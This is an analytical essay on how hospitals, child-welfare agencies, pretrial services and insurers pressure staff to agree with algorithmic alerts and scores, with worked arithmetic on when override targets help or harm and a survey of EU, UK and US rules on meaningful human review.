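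Nurses describe pressure from protocols and senior colleagues rather than from numerical targets. In 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, who received a sepsis alert about a patient and was sure it was wrong. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and said that a nurse who overrode an alert and was wrong risked discipline. She followed the protocol and took the patient's blood.

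If a hospital disciplines nurses for overriding alerts that turn out to be correct, even a nurse who is 95% sure that an alert is false has a reason to accept it. By her estimate, overriding it carries a 5% risk of discipline, while accepting it carries none, although the patient may have an unnecessary test. The log would then show an accepted alert that the nurse thought was almost certainly false.

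Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who did refuse. Adam Hart was working in a Nevada emergency department when the software flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, so her kidneys were failing and the fluid could build up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart still refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports staff judgment and does not replace it.

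The alert may have been valid, since the article does not say whether the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol prescribed in response to the alert. A hospital that disciplined nurses only when they overrode a valid alert could therefore punish a nurse for protecting a patient.

A rule that requires staff to respond to every alert can also produce perfect compliance. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but that bedside staff had to check every one. If they follow that policy, the response rate is 100% however many alerts are false. Mitchell said the checks took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said it tests the systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

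UC Davis handled another device better. It tried a chest sensor called BioButton for about a year, then decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over the hospital's existing monitors. Beebe found that the alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful, and said that nurses had been noticing problems in the sickest patients much sooner than the device detected them. Comparing when nurses and the device detected a problem is a much better test than counting how often nurses responded to the alerts.

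Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, based on several real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone able to override the software that sets staff shifts. That hospital's scheduling system would have a very low override rate because hardly anyone could override it. Wells and Park drew on focus groups, industry sources and news reports, which can reveal such problems but not how common they are.

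In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, half of the more than 2,300 respondents said their employer used software to estimate how much care patients needed. Of those, 69% said the software's estimates differed from their own. The respondents were not a random sample, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to reply to a union that was campaigning against such systems. The survey also does not show how often nurses and the software disagreed, or which of them was right.

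### Child welfare and pretrial services

The Allegheny County hotline workers who noticed faulty risk scores also had to consider what their managers expected. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed workers there and found that, when using the tool, they relied on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data and on their beliefs about what the model could and could not do. Workers also saw that the model predicted a child's long-term risk, while they were often more concerned with immediate safety.

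Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives also influenced whether workers agreed with a score. Unlike the other influences, these reflect nothing about the family or the model. A worker who agrees with a score to avoid a difficult conversation with a supervisor leaves the same log entry as one who thinks the score is right.

Pressure to agree could also affect fairness. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), some of the same researchers compared the county's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% with the tool alone, but was 9% with the workers' decisions. The smaller gap does not prove that the workers were more accurate, but pressing them to agree with the tool might have widened it without the county noticing.

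*Measuring What Matters* (2011), from the National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, recommends agreement with risk assessments as a performance measure for the pretrial services that assess and supervise defendants. One such measure is the "concurrence rate", the share of defendants whose supervision or detention matches their assessed risk. Another is how often staff follow their own risk criteria when they recommend release or detention.

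The guidance lists the concurrence rate as an outcome, alongside the shares of defendants who return to court and who avoid a new charge while on release. But concurrence measures only what officials did, so a court could raise it to 100% by following every score, including the wrong ones. The rate is still worth tracking because a low one may show that a court is jailing many people who were low-risk on its own assessment. The court would then need to review those cases to find out whether the judges or the scores were wrong.

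### When a target could be justified

The best argument for an adherence target is that staff may override so badly that the organisation would do better with fewer overrides. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study, for example, predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm they overrode. A second hypothetical office has the same model as the first, with 800 right recommendations and 200 wrong ones, and the same override rate of 20%, but its staff are no better than chance at spotting mistakes.

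| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong final decisions before the target | 160 | 320 |
| Wrong final decisions after overrides halve | 180 | 260 |

The same target adds 20 mistakes in the first office and prevents 60 in the second. In general, if staff drop a share *s* of their overrides evenly, the share of final decisions that are wrong changes by:

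s × [(1 − q)b − qa]

The first term in the brackets is the share of outputs that staff rightly override, and the second is the share they wrongly override. A target therefore reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are wrong. The threshold is higher if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than overriding a right one. If it does five times as much harm, wrong overrides must outnumber right ones by more than five to one.

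An organisation cannot learn this from the override rate, which was 20% in both offices. It needs to check a random sample of overrides against outcomes or expert reviews. It should do this before setting a target, because staff will then make fewer overrides, and those that remain may not resemble the ones they gave up. If the results favour a target, the organisation could introduce it for randomly chosen teams and compare outcomes for their patients or clients with those of other teams. Comparing agreement rates would show only that the target had led staff to override the model less often.

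Even a well-supported target should exempt overrides based on facts the model lacks, such as the catheter in Hart's patient. Staff also need to be free to depart from the target if the model breaks down. A strict target would have discouraged Allegheny's workers from correcting the faulty scores.

There are reasonable arguments for shorter nursing-home stays, but they don't justify keeping a case manager's patients within 1% of their projected length of stay. STAT reported that nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing for unnecessary care. A former naviHealth coordinator supported the algorithm because patients generally want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

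To justify that target, naviHealth would have to show that patients who left on the projected date did as well as similar patients who stayed longer. The company could not cite any peer-reviewed study comparing the algorithm's projections with patients' outcomes. A 2022 paper by an executive in charge of naviHealth and several colleagues reported savings of more than 20% per episode of care, but shorter stays would save money whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

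### When agreement looks like rubber-stamping

A manager with an adherence target would welcome an override rate of 1%, but a data-protection regulator might see it as a sign that nobody is checking the software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on people. European regulators advised in 2018 that adding a token human reviewer does not avoid the restriction, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

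The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, states in its AI guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as fully automated. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

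Reviewers may agree with a model often because it is good, so regulators would be wrong to treat frequent agreement as proof of rubber-stamping. The British guidance avoids this mistake because its criteria also include whether reviewers can show that they assessed the outputs. An organisation could provide that evidence by recording reviewers' judgments before they see the model's, or by testing whether they catch deliberately inserted errors.

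Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be as misguided as setting a maximum. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and staff try to look independent by overriding 50 of its 1,000 recommendations at random. About 47 or 48 of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Legal protection for staff who override

Laws that require human judgment do not necessarily protect the people who exercise it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for physicians and other qualified professionals. Medicare has also told insurers that from 2024 they cannot rely on their own technology to deny care, according to STAT. These rules do not stop an employer from counting how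 often staff disagree with the software.

Some older employment laws offer more direct protection, although legislators did not write them with algorithms in mind. Texas, for example, bars employers from punishing a nurse for refusing to break the state's nursing rules, provided the nurse explains why at the time. A Texas nurse in Hart's position might be able to rely on that law.

A right to refuse orders would be much less useful to a case manager with a length-of-stay target, because a supervisor may never need to order the case manager to send a particular patient home. The pressure comes from a monthly total, and any one extension might be acceptable if other patients left early. A law to protect these staff would have to restrict employers' use of agreement rates in appraisals, pay and discipline.
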